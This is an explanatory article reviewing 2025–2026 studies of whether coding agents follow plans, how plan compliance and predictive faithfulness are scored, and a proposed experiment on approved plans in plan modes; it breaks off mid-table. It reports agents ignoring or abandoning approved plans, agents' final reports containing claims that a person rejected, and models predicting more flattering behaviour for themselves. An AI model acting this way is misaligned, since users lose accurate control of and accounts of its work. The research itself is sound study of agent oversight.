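A developer can correct and approve a plan and still get something else if the agent doesn't follow it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely agents follow plans in *From Plan to Action*, using 16,991 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source harness in which a model tries to fix GitHub issues. They tested four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Mistral's Devstral-small, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Each model worked under eight plan settings on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, and on a small set from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

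SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases:

- Navigate: find and read the files relevant to the issue.
- Reproduce: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch: edit the application's code to fix the bug.
- Validate: run the reproduction test and write further tests of the fix.

The plan is in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's context. The harness does not enforce it, so any compliance comes from the model.

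### How the scores work

Liu and colleagues' software labels each action in a run with its phase and compares the result with the plan. Let $P$ be the set of phases in the plan and $A$ the set of phases that occur at least once in the run. There are three component scores:

- Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that occur, $C = |P \cap A| / |P|$.
- Order compliance is the share of planned phases that first occur in the right relative order, $O = L / |P|$. To find $L$, write down the step at which each phase first occurs, in the plan's order, and count the longest increasing sequence that one can get by deleting numbers from the list.
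- Phase fidelity is $F = |P| / |P \cup A|$, which falls when the agent does kinds of work that aren't in the plan.

Overall plan compliance is their geometric mean, $(C \times O \times F)^{1/3}$. A zero on any component makes the whole score zero.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent started writing reproduction tests before it had read the relevant code. The plan's four phases were navigation, reproduction, patching and validation, and they first occurred at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10 respectively. Deleting the 5 leaves the other three in increasing order, so order compliance is 3/4. All four phases occurred, and if no others did, the overall score is $(1 \times 0.75 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.91$, although the agent's fix didn't resolve the issue.

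In another example, the agent read files for three steps, patched the code at the fourth and submitted the patch without testing it. Two of the four phases occurred, in the right order, so phase and order compliance are both 0.5. Fidelity is 1 because the agent did nothing outside the plan. The overall score is $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3} \approx 0.63$, and this fix failed too.

Skipping a phase lowers both phase and order compliance, so it counts twice. The scores also don't measure how well the agent carried out a phase, so one careless test counts as validation. Suppose an agent adding password reset reads the login code, writes a failing test, builds the feature and tests it. It would score 1 even if it made the reset links last 24 hours when the developer had asked for one hour. The scores therefore measure whether an agent follows a general way of working, which is a much weaker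 requirement than following every line of a plan.

### Results with the standard plan

The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified. The component scores are averages over the runs that solved the issue.

| Model | Issues solved | Phase | Order | Fidelity | Overall, solved runs | Overall, unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
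| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Devstral-small almost always went through all four phases in order. Its fidelity was 0.80, the score a run gets when it follows a four-phase plan but adds one other kind of work ($4/5$). It often ran the project's existing tests, which the plan doesn't mention. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but frequently left phases out. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction on easy issues and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

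Solved runs had higher plan compliance than unsolved ones for three of the four models, but the difference was statistically significant only for Devstral-small ($p = 0.00001$) and DeepSeek-R1 ($p = 0.032$). Even for those two, the difference doesn't show that following the plan caused the success. A run that gets stuck early may never reach validation, so failure can also cause low compliance. GPT-5 mini's unsolved runs had slightly higher compliance than its solved ones, probably because it kept to the plan on the issues that were hardest for it.

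### What the agents did without a plan

Removing the plan from the prompt tests its effect more directly. All four models solved fewer issues without it. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and much larger for the DeepSeek models, especially R1.

Without a plan, Devstral-small still mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated. GPT-5 mini did the same but often skipped reproduction. The DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched. Devstral-small's near-perfect phase and order scores under the standard plan are poor evidence that it was following the plan, since it worked much the same way without it.

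DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, had the lowest compliance scores of the four models in unsolved runs, yet removing the plan reduced its performance the most. Liu and colleagues conclude that a plan can improve an agent's step-by-step reasoning even when the agent doesn't follow it properly.

Each model also solved some issues only when it had no plan: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Much of this was chance. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, between 99 and 213 of the 500 issues, depending on the model, were solved in some runs but not in others. Without those issues, the counts fall to 4, 16, 4 and 7. In the cases they inspected, the standard plan had led the agent to write an incorrect reproduction test, and the agent then kept changing its fix to pass that test. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and got the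 fix right, though it may have memorized the answer in training.

### What happened when the plan changed

Liu and colleagues then altered the standard plan in six ways. The table shows how this changed the number of issues solved by three of the models, compared with the standard plan.

| Change to the plan | Devstral-small | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove reproduction | Clear drop | Clear drop | Drop |
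| Remove validation | Smaller drop than without reproduction | Large drop | Slight drop |
| Run existing tests at the start and end | Minimal drop | Minimal drop | Larger drop |
| Summarize the changes at the end | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Patch before reproducing | Moderate drop | Moderate drop | Almost no change |
| Repeat the plan every five steps | Improvement | Improvement | Improvement |

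DeepSeek-R1 isn't in the table because it often failed to make working tool calls when the plan changed. When the plan left out reproduction, it wrote tool calls as plain text on 349 issues, and the harness couldn't run them. It did the same on 413 issues when the only change was a request for a summary at the end. These runs show that a small change to a prompt can break a model, but they are almost no evidence of whether it would have followed the plan.

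Adding a step to run existing tests made little difference to Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran them. DeepSeek-V3 didn't normally run them, and the long test output probably shifted its focus from finding the bug to setting up the test environment. The summary was harmless for these three models because it came after the repair.

When the plan was reordered to put patching before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small usually still reproduced the bug first. This is the clearest example of a model keeping a habit against instructions. An agent that ignored the change completely might first perform the new plan's steps in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. The longest increasing sequence contains three of the four steps, which gives an order score of 0.75, exactly Devstral-small's average in solved runs. The habit was probably better than the instruction, because reproducing a bug first helps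 confirm where it is.

DeepSeek-V3 had no such habit and often went straight to patching, as the reordered plan required. It solved 196 issues instead of 191, but the gain disappears after excluding issues with inconsistent results.

Reminding agents of the plan every five steps was the only change that consistently improved results. As a run gets longer, agents have to follow the plan amid a growing amount of file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning, and the reminders helped keep them from wandering into unrelated parts of the project. Compliance rose mainly for DeepSeek-V3. In DeepSeek-R1's unsolved runs, it averaged only 0.42 with reminders, compared with 0.72 under the standard plan.

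### Why a poor plan did worse than no plan

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents perform worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. DeepSeek-R1's broken tool calls make the effect look larger than it is, so GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small provide better evidence.

Both models wrote reproduction tests less consistently when the plan left that phase out than when they had no plan. With no plan, they fell back on their habits. The incomplete plan listed only navigation, patching and validation, which seems to have partly suppressed the reproduction step even though nothing in the plan forbade it. The agents lost some of the benefit of their training and gained nothing in return.

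In some runs, agents still made up for a step missing from the plan by doing it out of habit. A few issues were solved only under the plan without validation, but Liu and colleagues found that the agents had validated those fixes anyway. Liu and colleagues think these habits come from training, and that models may have overfitted to the standard workflow. They infer this from the models' behavior, since they didn't test different ways of training the same model.

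A developer reviewing a plan could run into the same problem. If the password-reset plan lists the files to change but leaves out tests, an agent that would normally test its work might test it less. The developer would need to look for missing steps as well as wrong ones.

### The harder benchmark

Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. The DeepSeek models in particular spent much of their effort alternating between navigation and patching, and often didn't reach validation. Agents also gave up earlier on writing reproduction tests and relied more on the project's existing tests.

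One explanation is difficulty. According to Epoch AI, a research group, most issues in SWE-bench Verified would take an engineer less than an hour. Another is contamination, meaning that a model has seen the benchmark's issues or solutions in training. Epoch AI rates this risk as high for SWE-bench Verified, whereas SWE-bench Pro's creators chose projects whose licenses make them less likely to be in training data. An agent might appear to follow a plan because it is repeating a way of solving the issue that it learned in training.

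Within SWE-bench Verified, there is some evidence that agents follow plans less closely on harder issues. In unsolved runs, DeepSeek-V3's average plan-following score was 0.81 on easy issues and 0.64 on hard ones, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 0.81 to 0.68. But the averages for DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small hardly changed, and in solved runs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 mini scored higher on hard issues than on easy ones.

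The comparison with SWE-bench Pro uses only 31 issues, so each one changes a model's success rate by 3.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues started with 266 issues and kept those that at least one model had solved under the standard plan, because the models failed on most of the others. This selection favors the standard plan, since an issue that a model solved once by luck counts as a success for that plan and may well become a failure under another. The sample can suggest that compliance is lower on harder work, but it is too small and skewed to rank the plans reliably.

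The same group later published a larger comparison, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026). It used software to detect when agents patched before finding the bug, finished without a patch or submitted a fix without validating it. The two weaker models committed these violations more often on SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark, than on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V3 did so on 80.7% of Pro issues and 28.2% of Verified issues, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 43.9% and 7.7%. MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest of the three models, did so on 1.9% of Pro issues and 6.2% of Verified issues. The software also gave the agents advice when it found a problem, so these figures don't describe agents working alone.

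### Do these results apply to plan modes?

SWE-agent's plan would suit almost any bug and contains no information about the one at hand. In the workflow Anthropic teaches for Claude Code's plan mode, an engineer gives the agent a specification, corrects the plan it writes and commits the approved version to the project for later checks. Such a plan can include decisions that the model could not have learned in training, such as the one-hour limit on reset links.

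It isn't obvious whether an agent will follow a specific plan more closely than a general one. A specific plan leaves the agent less room to fall back on its habits but gives it more details to get wrong. An approved plan usually enters the context after the agent has explored the code. This puts it closer to the edits than a system prompt and makes it less likely to assume something false about the project. But hundreds of tool calls can follow the plan, and the benefit of reminders suggests its influence could fade too.

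The study also had no users. A model might follow a plan more closely if it is told that a person has read and approved it, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

The study's models were also far from the best. An archived leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, ranks GPT-5 mini 77th on SWE-bench Verified, with 60.8% of issues solved. The study is therefore strong evidence that an agent can treat a plan as optional, but a poor guide to how often agents in late 2026 do so.

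### Newer models and more specific plans

The best recent evidence on specific plans comes from another kind of programming. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026), agents built programs that predict faults and wear in machines such as bearings, batteries and jet engines. The agents worked on 24 public datasets, with up to two hours for each program, and the researchers tested the programs on machines or operating conditions the agents hadn't seen. Each program's score is the percentage by which it reduces a simple baseline's prediction error.

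One agent used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and another used the weaker GPT-6 Luna. After each run, a separate session described the finished design in a plan of about 500 words, with no code. Chen and colleagues gave each agent's plans to the other, with instructions to depart from them only where they conflicted with the task. They also had the agents write plans from a description of the task and the layout of the files, without seeing any of the data.

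| Plan the agent followed | Astra's score | Luna's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 31.0 |
| The other agent's plan, based on work with the data | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| Its own plan, written without seeing the data | 29.5 | 26.0 |

Astra could score much higher than Luna, but when it followed Luna's plans, its score fell almost exactly to Luna's level. On 16 of the 44 dataset splits where a comparison was informative, Astra's program made the same predictions as Luna's, although Astra wrote its own code without seeing Luna's. Astra scored 42.6 when it followed simplified versions of its own plans, so following a plan wasn't harmful in itself.

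These results suggest that a strong recent model can follow a detailed plan very closely, including a bad one. They also support Liu and colleagues' finding that a poor plan can be worse than none. Each agent did worse with its own early plan than when it was free to change its approach as it learned about the data. A plan mode falls between these two cases, because the agent can read the project before planning but can't try a change.

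How closely an agent follows a plan may depend a lot on whether it is told to follow the plan or to treat it as advice. Astra's early plans made little difference to Luna's results when Luna received them as advice instead of instructions. If a tool presents a plan as binding, the agent may follow the plan's mistakes, but if the tool presents it as a suggestion, the agent may largely ignore it.

Chen and colleagues tested model building rather than changes to an existing codebase, and ran most of their configurations once. Both agents came from the same company, which may have made it easier for one to follow the other's plan. The researchers judged compliance mainly from the results, so Astra may have departed from the plans in ways that didn't affect its predictions.

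Smaller models may fail to follow a plan because they can't carry it out. Qwen3.6, an open model that can run on a single workstation, delivered a working program in 57% of runs without a plan but only 32% with Astra's plans. Most of its failures came from running out of time. With Luna's simpler plans, it delivered a program in 53% of runs. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer open models, including Qwen3.6, on plans the agents wrote themselves. Only 12% to 25% of these models' SWE-bench Verified runs kept every step in order.

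A specific plan can still help a model that is able to use it. In Hayashi, Pang and colleagues' *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), an agent attempted an issue, wrote a short plan based on what it had learned and then tried again with the plan. This raised GPT-5's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 7.2% in relative terms. The gain includes the effect of whatever the agent learned in its first attempt, and an agent in plan mode plans without making one.

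### When an agent should depart from the plan

Liu and colleagues used the same method in their monitoring study, but with a stronger model writing the new plan. On SWE-bench Pro, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 13.2% to 18.2%, but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 21.8% to 18.8% and MiniMax-M2.5's from 52.5% to 50.4%. They found the plans were often very specific and wrong, giving exact line numbers or code to insert, and the agents followed them anyway.

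In one case, the plan included an instruction to add a class to a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and finished without a patch. It had solved the same issue with SWE-agent's ordinary plan. A good engineer would have dropped the instruction once it was clear the file didn't exist, so full compliance can't always be the right goal.

Other departures add something useful. When the monitoring software's advice led agents to run extra tests, fidelity sometimes fell in runs that succeeded. Devstral-small also scored 0.80 partly because it tends to run existing tests, which most developers would want. A score that counts every addition as a fault doesn't distinguish these tests from an administrator's page that nobody asked for.

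Liu and colleagues want developers to train models to follow the plans they receive, but also to reason and adapt instead of repeating a memorized workflow. Some toolmakers have made their plans more flexible for similar reasons. Warp, which makes a terminal with a built-in coding agent, described its earlier plans as rigid and replaced them with task lists that the agent keeps updating. It reported a 2% improvement on SWE-bench from adding the lists, but this doesn't show how much of the gain came from flexibility and how much from having a list at all.

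Departing from a plan is harder to justify when a user has approved it, because some lines record what the user wants and others what the agent believed about the code. In the password-reset plan, the developer chose the one-hour limit. The agent is unlikely to find anything in the repository showing that the developer wanted 24 hours, so it has no good reason to change the limit on its own.

The line about reusing the existing mail function is different because it depends on an assumption about the code. If the function turns out to skip unconfirmed addresses, the agent should depart from that line. It could write a separate function for reset emails, which would leave everything else unchanged. Changing the shared function would also affect the newsletters, so the agent should ask before doing that.

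## Whether an agent's own plan predicts what it does

A developer who approves a plan without editing it is using it as a forecast. They read that the agent will add one table, two pages and a link that lasts 24 hours, and expect to find them in the code. Many of the plans in the previous section came from a harness, a stronger model or another agent, so the main question was whether the agent followed them. When an agent writes its own plan, the forecast can be accurate even if the agent never uses the plan again.

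### How to measure the gain

To measure predictive faithfulness, two readers assign probabilities to what the agent might do. One sees only the task, meaning the user's request and the repository, and the other also sees the plan. The score uses the probability each gave to what the agent actually did. If $x_i$ is the task in run $i$, $p_i$ the plan, $a_i$ the agent's actions and $q$ the reader's probability, the average gain over $n$ runs is

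$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log_2 q(a_i \mid x_i, p_i) - \log_2 q(a_i \mid x_i)\right]$

The result is measured in bits, and a gain of one bit on a run means the plan doubled the probability the reader gave to what happened.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader who has seen only the password-reset task gives 24-hour links a probability of 0.3 and one-hour links 0.6. The plan specifies 24 hours, so someone who has read it gives 24-hour links 0.9 and one-hour links 0.05. If the agent sets 24 hours, the gain is $\log_2(0.9/0.3) \approx 1.58$ bits. If it sets one hour, the loss is $\log_2(0.6/0.05) \approx 3.58$ bits, which is more than the gain from two such correct lines. A line about storing reset tokens gains almost nothing, because most readers would expect that anyway.

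The score therefore depends on the reader as well as the plan. For an ideal reader, whose probabilities match the true frequencies, the expected gain is the mutual information between plan and actions given the task, which is never negative. A real reader's gain can be negative if they trust a misleading plan.

How well a plan predicts an agent's behavior also depends on which actions the reader has to predict. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) tested ways to predict the next object an agent would visit when it moved somewhere new. A predictor that used the latest tool output had the right answer among its top three guesses 32.6% of the time, compared with 5.8% for one that used the dependencies in the code. A user approving a plan can't see those outputs because they don't exist yet. Asking the user to predict choices that end up in the code therefore makes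 more sense than asking them to predict each tool call.

The closest published measure comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Other models then predicted its answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

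$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$

If accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, for example, the score would be $0.06/0.20 = 30\%$. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations did help others predict their decisions. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, so a user approving a single plan could still be misled, even if explanations help on average. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, then chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

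### A plan can predict without having any influence

A plan has causal influence if changing it changes what the agent does. *Project Ariadne* (2026) defines a similar test for reasoning, which replaces one step with a contradictory one, reruns the agent from that point and compares the answers. The edited-plan test applies the same procedure to a line of the plan.

Here is another invented example. Agents A and B both write a password-reset plan with 24-hour links. When the developer approves it unchanged, each agent sets 24 hours in 19 of 20 runs and one hour in the other. The developer then edits the line to one hour and approves the new version. Agent A now sets one hour in 19 of 20 runs, while Agent B still does so in only one. The influence of the edit is

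$I = P(\text{one hour} \mid \text{edited plan}) - P(\text{one hour} \mid \text{original plan})$

This is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$ for Agent A and zero for Agent B. The original plans predicted both agents equally well, but Agent B's plan only described what it was going to do anyway, perhaps because it had copied the 24 hours from a setting elsewhere in the project. A developer who never edits plans cannot tell the two agents apart.

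### Keeping every declared step in order

Oota and colleagues found that few coding runs kept every planned step in order. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks: household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and SWE-bench Verified. Each model chose a type of plan, wrote the plan and passed it to an ordinary agent loop running the same model. The plan was in the context, but nothing in the loop enforced it.

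A rule-based program then removed any text that didn't describe an action and matched the remaining steps to the agent's actions. A run passed only if the agent carried out every step the program could score in the declared order, though it could do other things in between. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified runs that passed.

| Model | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps |
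|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.1 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 |

The figures for the other benchmarks ranged from 21.5% for Gemma on household tasks to 67.9% for DeepSeek on WebArena. The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three benchmarks including SWE-bench, but Gemma's SWE-bench figure in the detailed results is well below 22%.

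Agents keep fewer long plans than short ones partly because a plan counts as kept only if every step is kept. If an agent had an 80% chance of keeping each step, independently of the others, it would keep a three-step plan 51% of the time ($0.8^3$) and a seven-step plan only 21% of the time ($0.8^7$). The results mean that a user shouldn't expect an agent to keep every step of a long plan, but they don't establish that agents become less careful with longer plans.

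The check is also uncertain. Two people judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on 71%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.35. The program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.31 and 0.34). In one run that was hard to judge, the agent planned to carry two pillows to a sofa one at a time, but it tried to take both on its first visit to the armchair, then went back for the second anyway. The researchers didn't validate the check on coding runs. They also limited each run to 24 steps in the environment, so some agents may have run out of steps before finishing their plans.

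Even a perfect check would measure whether the agent followed its plan (plan compliance), not whether a reader could use the plan to predict what the agent would do (predictive faithfulness). An agent that does the third step before the second fails the check, even if the plan listed exactly which files would change. The check would also pass an agent that carries out "find the bug, fix it, run the tests", although a reader couldn't tell from that plan what the agent would change.

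### Executors that impose the plan

Oota and colleagues also built four executors that make the plan's structure part of the program running the agent:

- The predefined executor follows a fixed list of steps and never replans.
- The sequential executor carries out one step, looks at the result and revises the rest of the plan if necessary.
- The hierarchical executor splits the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers.
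- The search executor writes up to four plans, tries each from a fresh start and has a model pick the best attempt.

The hierarchical executor solved the highest percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues for all three models, as the table shows. In the last column, the model chose which executor to use for each task.

| Model | No plan | Plan with generic executor | Hierarchical executor | Model's choice |
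|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 44.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 29.0 | 25.7 |

DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 0.36 with the generic executor to 0.44 with the hierarchical one. But its success rate with no plan was slightly higher than 0.36, so the hierarchical executor's gain over working without a plan was about six percentage points. The hierarchical executor also changes more than compliance, because it divides the job among workers, which might help even if the division had nothing to do with a declared plan.

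Imposing a structure doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes its plan either. On household tasks, the hierarchical executor completed the whole plan within its budget only 30% to 41% of the time. The sequential executor completed every plan, but it could revise the remaining steps as it went, so a user who had approved the first version might not recognize the completed one.

### Real sessions and model judges

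Benchmarks don't show how far agents depart from their plans in everyday work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined a public collection of 5,851 sessions by real developers, 83% of them in Claude Code. In the 2,646 sessions with both a stated plan and a log of actions, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of planned steps. On average, about 64% of the steps appeared in the log in the planned order. These measures are much more lenient than Oota and colleagues' check, which fails a whole run if one step is missing.

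These were mostly informal plans, including to-do lists and remarks such as "I'll read the config", and the researchers didn't analyze user-approved plans separately. They also sorted every action into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. A plan to edit the login page would therefore match an edit to any file, which makes agents look more consistent than they were. The language model that extracted the plans also added steps that weren't in the text, which could make agents look less consistent. In a sample checked by hand, these made up 19% of the extracted steps.

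Departing from the plan had no detectable connection with whether the developer later changed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Many departures were probably sensible or unimportant, so counting them is a poor way to measure harm.

Judging whether a specific step happened takes more understanding than matching action types, and researchers often give this job to another language model. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the job among several such judges. Its Goal-Plan-Action framework separately assesses whether the agent met the user's goal, whether its plan was good and whether its actions followed the plan. It also covers the choice and use of tools, logical consistency and efficiency. A single overall grade would not show whether an agent followed a bad plan closely or reached the goal by abandoning its plan.

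On records of a web research agent, the plan-adherence judge found 89.2% of the adherence errors that people had identified. Its precision was only 52.3%, so nearly half its flags didn't match errors people had put in that category. With 65 such errors in the test set, that is about 58 caught and 53 false alarms. Jia and colleagues argue that some of the false alarms were real errors the annotators had missed. The judge's overall adherence scores correlated closely with a person's (0.917), so it may be better at grading a whole run than at finding exactly where the agent departed from its plan. Jia and colleagues couldn't test the judge on their coding records because the coding agent didn't write explicit plans.

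Other model judges are too generous. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model check claims in agents' final reports against the logs, it accepted 67% of a sample of 99, while a person accepted 36%. Model ratings of plan quality can also be poor predictors of success. In Oota and colleagues' study of household tasks, a model's scores for the plans had almost no correlation with success (at most 0.18). DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 out of 3 with the generic executor, but the executor completed only 48% of the tasks.

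### What models can predict about themselves

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found little sign of the self-knowledge that would help an agent's plan predict its actions. The study measured how often models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and asked the models to predict these rates. Predictions from a general description had a correlation of only 0.04 with actual behavior. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked just as well (0.28). Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves than about agents in general.

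Mayne and colleagues got a more favorable result. A model's explanation of its own answer helped predictors more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. The difference was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. However, explaining one answer is easier than estimating a rate across many situations, which was the task in the other study. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), some researchers attribute any such advantage to privileged access, while others think models simply predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself.

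A plan differs from both kinds of statement because it comes before the work and usually stays in the context. But it may match what the agent does mainly because any competent agent would do the same things. A test should therefore compare its accuracy with that of another model's plan for the same task.

Research on stated reasoning suggests that an agent usually does what it has just said it will do. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and compared each stated decision with the move that followed. When the model put its decision in an explicit tag, the move differed from it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When software had to extract the decision from ordinary prose, measured disagreement was 22–26%, mostly because of extraction errors. Similar errors may explain some apparent departures from written plans.

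Reasoning can also influence the action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) transplanted reasoning from one decision into another in simple grid worlds and found that the action followed the transplanted text. How strongly this happens depends on training. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted plausible but wrong reasons for an action. The original model followed them 81.75% of the time, and a version trained to compare actions critically followed them 28.25% of the time. The trained version is better at resisting mistakes, but a similar habit could make an agent resist a user's correction to its plan.

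A plan also has to affect actions well beyond the next one. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, replayed recorded runs with and without the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan, and compared the model's internal activity. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference shrank about fourfold from the first action after the plan to the second, while in Qwen3 it grew over time. A small difference doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the plan, because its later reasoning may repeat parts of the plan, and those repeated parts remained in both versions. The contrast between the models is another reason not to assume that a result for one agent holds for another.

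### An experiment on real plan modes

None of these studies measured both how well user-approved plans predict an agent's actions and how much they influence them. Doing so requires stopping a session at approval and continuing it several times from there. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) describes a harness that could be adapted for this. The harness withholds the editing tools while the agent investigates, saves the finished plan to a file and then restores the tools. Researchers could copy the conversation and repository at that moment and start every run from that copy. They could then repeat the main comparisons in Claude Code, which users can start in plan mode from the command line (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026).

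The experiment might use 60 tasks, each containing a choice between two options. Both options should work in the existing code, because a good agent should reject an edit that can't work. A program should also be able to tell which option the agent took. For password reset, the program could request a link, move the clock forward two hours and try to open the link. This would avoid both the parsing problem that Wang found and the need for a model judge.

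To measure how well a plan predicts what the agent does, the researchers would randomly divide readers into three groups. One would see the task and repository, another would also see the agent's plan, and the last would see a different model's plan instead. Before the run, each reader would give probabilities for the agent's choice and for which files it would change. The researchers should set a minimum probability, such as 1%, because a reader who gave zero probability to what happened would get an infinitely bad score. The difference in scores between readers who saw the agent's own plan and those who saw the other model's plan would show how much of the forecast is specific to that agent.

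To measure influence, they would run the agent under four conditions:

| Condition | What the agent works from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The plan it wrote | Shows how often it makes the planned choice |
| Edited | The same plan with the choice switched | Gives the influence, compared with the original |
| Reworded | The same plan and choice in different words | Shows how much a change of wording matters by itself |
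| No plan | A copy saved just before it wrote the plan | Shows what it would have done anyway |

The first three conditions should each run both with the planning conversation kept and with it cleared, which Claude Code already has an option to do. If an edit to the plan takes effect only after the conversation is cleared, the agent is probably relying on its earlier discussion over the approved text. Clearing can also make the agent worse at its task. In a test by Mehta and Datta, Llama's success on household tasks fell from 56.7% to 20.7% when the harness dropped older messages but kept the plan.

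A weak effect might also come from the edit itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that inserting text a model hadn't written had small and unstable effects on its decisions, compared with choosing among texts the model had generated. It also found that models tend to restate important planning sentences after someone removes them. Researchers could therefore have the agent write many plans from the same exploration and use one that happens to contain the choice the edit would introduce. If that plan changes the outcome but a user's edit doesn't, the agent can follow the plan but gives the correction little weight.

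The timing also needs checking, because an edited plan's influence may fade during the work. Delivering the plan just before the first source-code edit, as *PAUSE* (2026) does with its plans, or repeating the changed line later would help show whether it does.

With five runs per task in each condition, the experiment would need 2,100 runs, fewer than Smékal's study of specifications used. If the standard deviation of the influence across tasks were 0.4, which is a guess, the standard error of the average would be $0.4/\sqrt{60} \approx 0.05$. That would be precise enough to distinguish Agent A from Agent B, and probably to detect an agent that ignores one correction in five.

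## What an approved plan leaves undecided

An open decision is a choice that affects the result but that the approved plan does not settle. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) formally defines a very similar concept, the implicit assumption. An assumption is implicit if the prompt doesn't state it, the generated code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but make the program behave differently on some input.

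Replacing "prompt" with "plan" gives a workable but slightly narrow test for an open decision. For example, an application could store password-reset tokens as readable text or as hashes, which are scrambled versions that nobody can practically reverse. Every page would behave the same way, but someone who stole a copy of the database could use the readable tokens to take over accounts.

Plan granularity is how specifically a plan settles the choices in a task. "Store the reset tokens" is coarse, and "store a hash of each token with its expiry time" is finer. A long plan can still be coarse if, for example, it names forty files to change but omits how long the reset links last.

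### One plan, many programs

When a user approves a plan, they narrow the choice to the programs that satisfy it, and the agent then picks one of them. Each line that settles an open decision leaves fewer programs to choose from, but a plan short enough to read will rarely leave only one.

Even carefully reviewed text can be satisfied by different programs. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, had prompts that left at least one requirement ambiguous. In two of these tasks, every attempt passed the official tests but failed a new test based on the reference solution, because the agents' code and the reference solution implemented different coherent readings of the prompt. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to look for tests that enforce details the task never states. The models flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench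 Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. Leading agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others, although the flagged tasks may also be harder in other ways.

In earlier versions of the password-reset example, the plan gave a lifetime for the links. Suppose the developer instead approves this shorter plan:

1. Add a database table for reset tokens.
2. Add a page where a visitor enters an email address.
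3. Email a link containing a token, using the existing mail function.
4. Add a page where the visitor sets a new password.
5. Write tests for the feature and run the full test suite.

The plan is sensible, and it permits either option in every row of this table.

| Open decision | Two options | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
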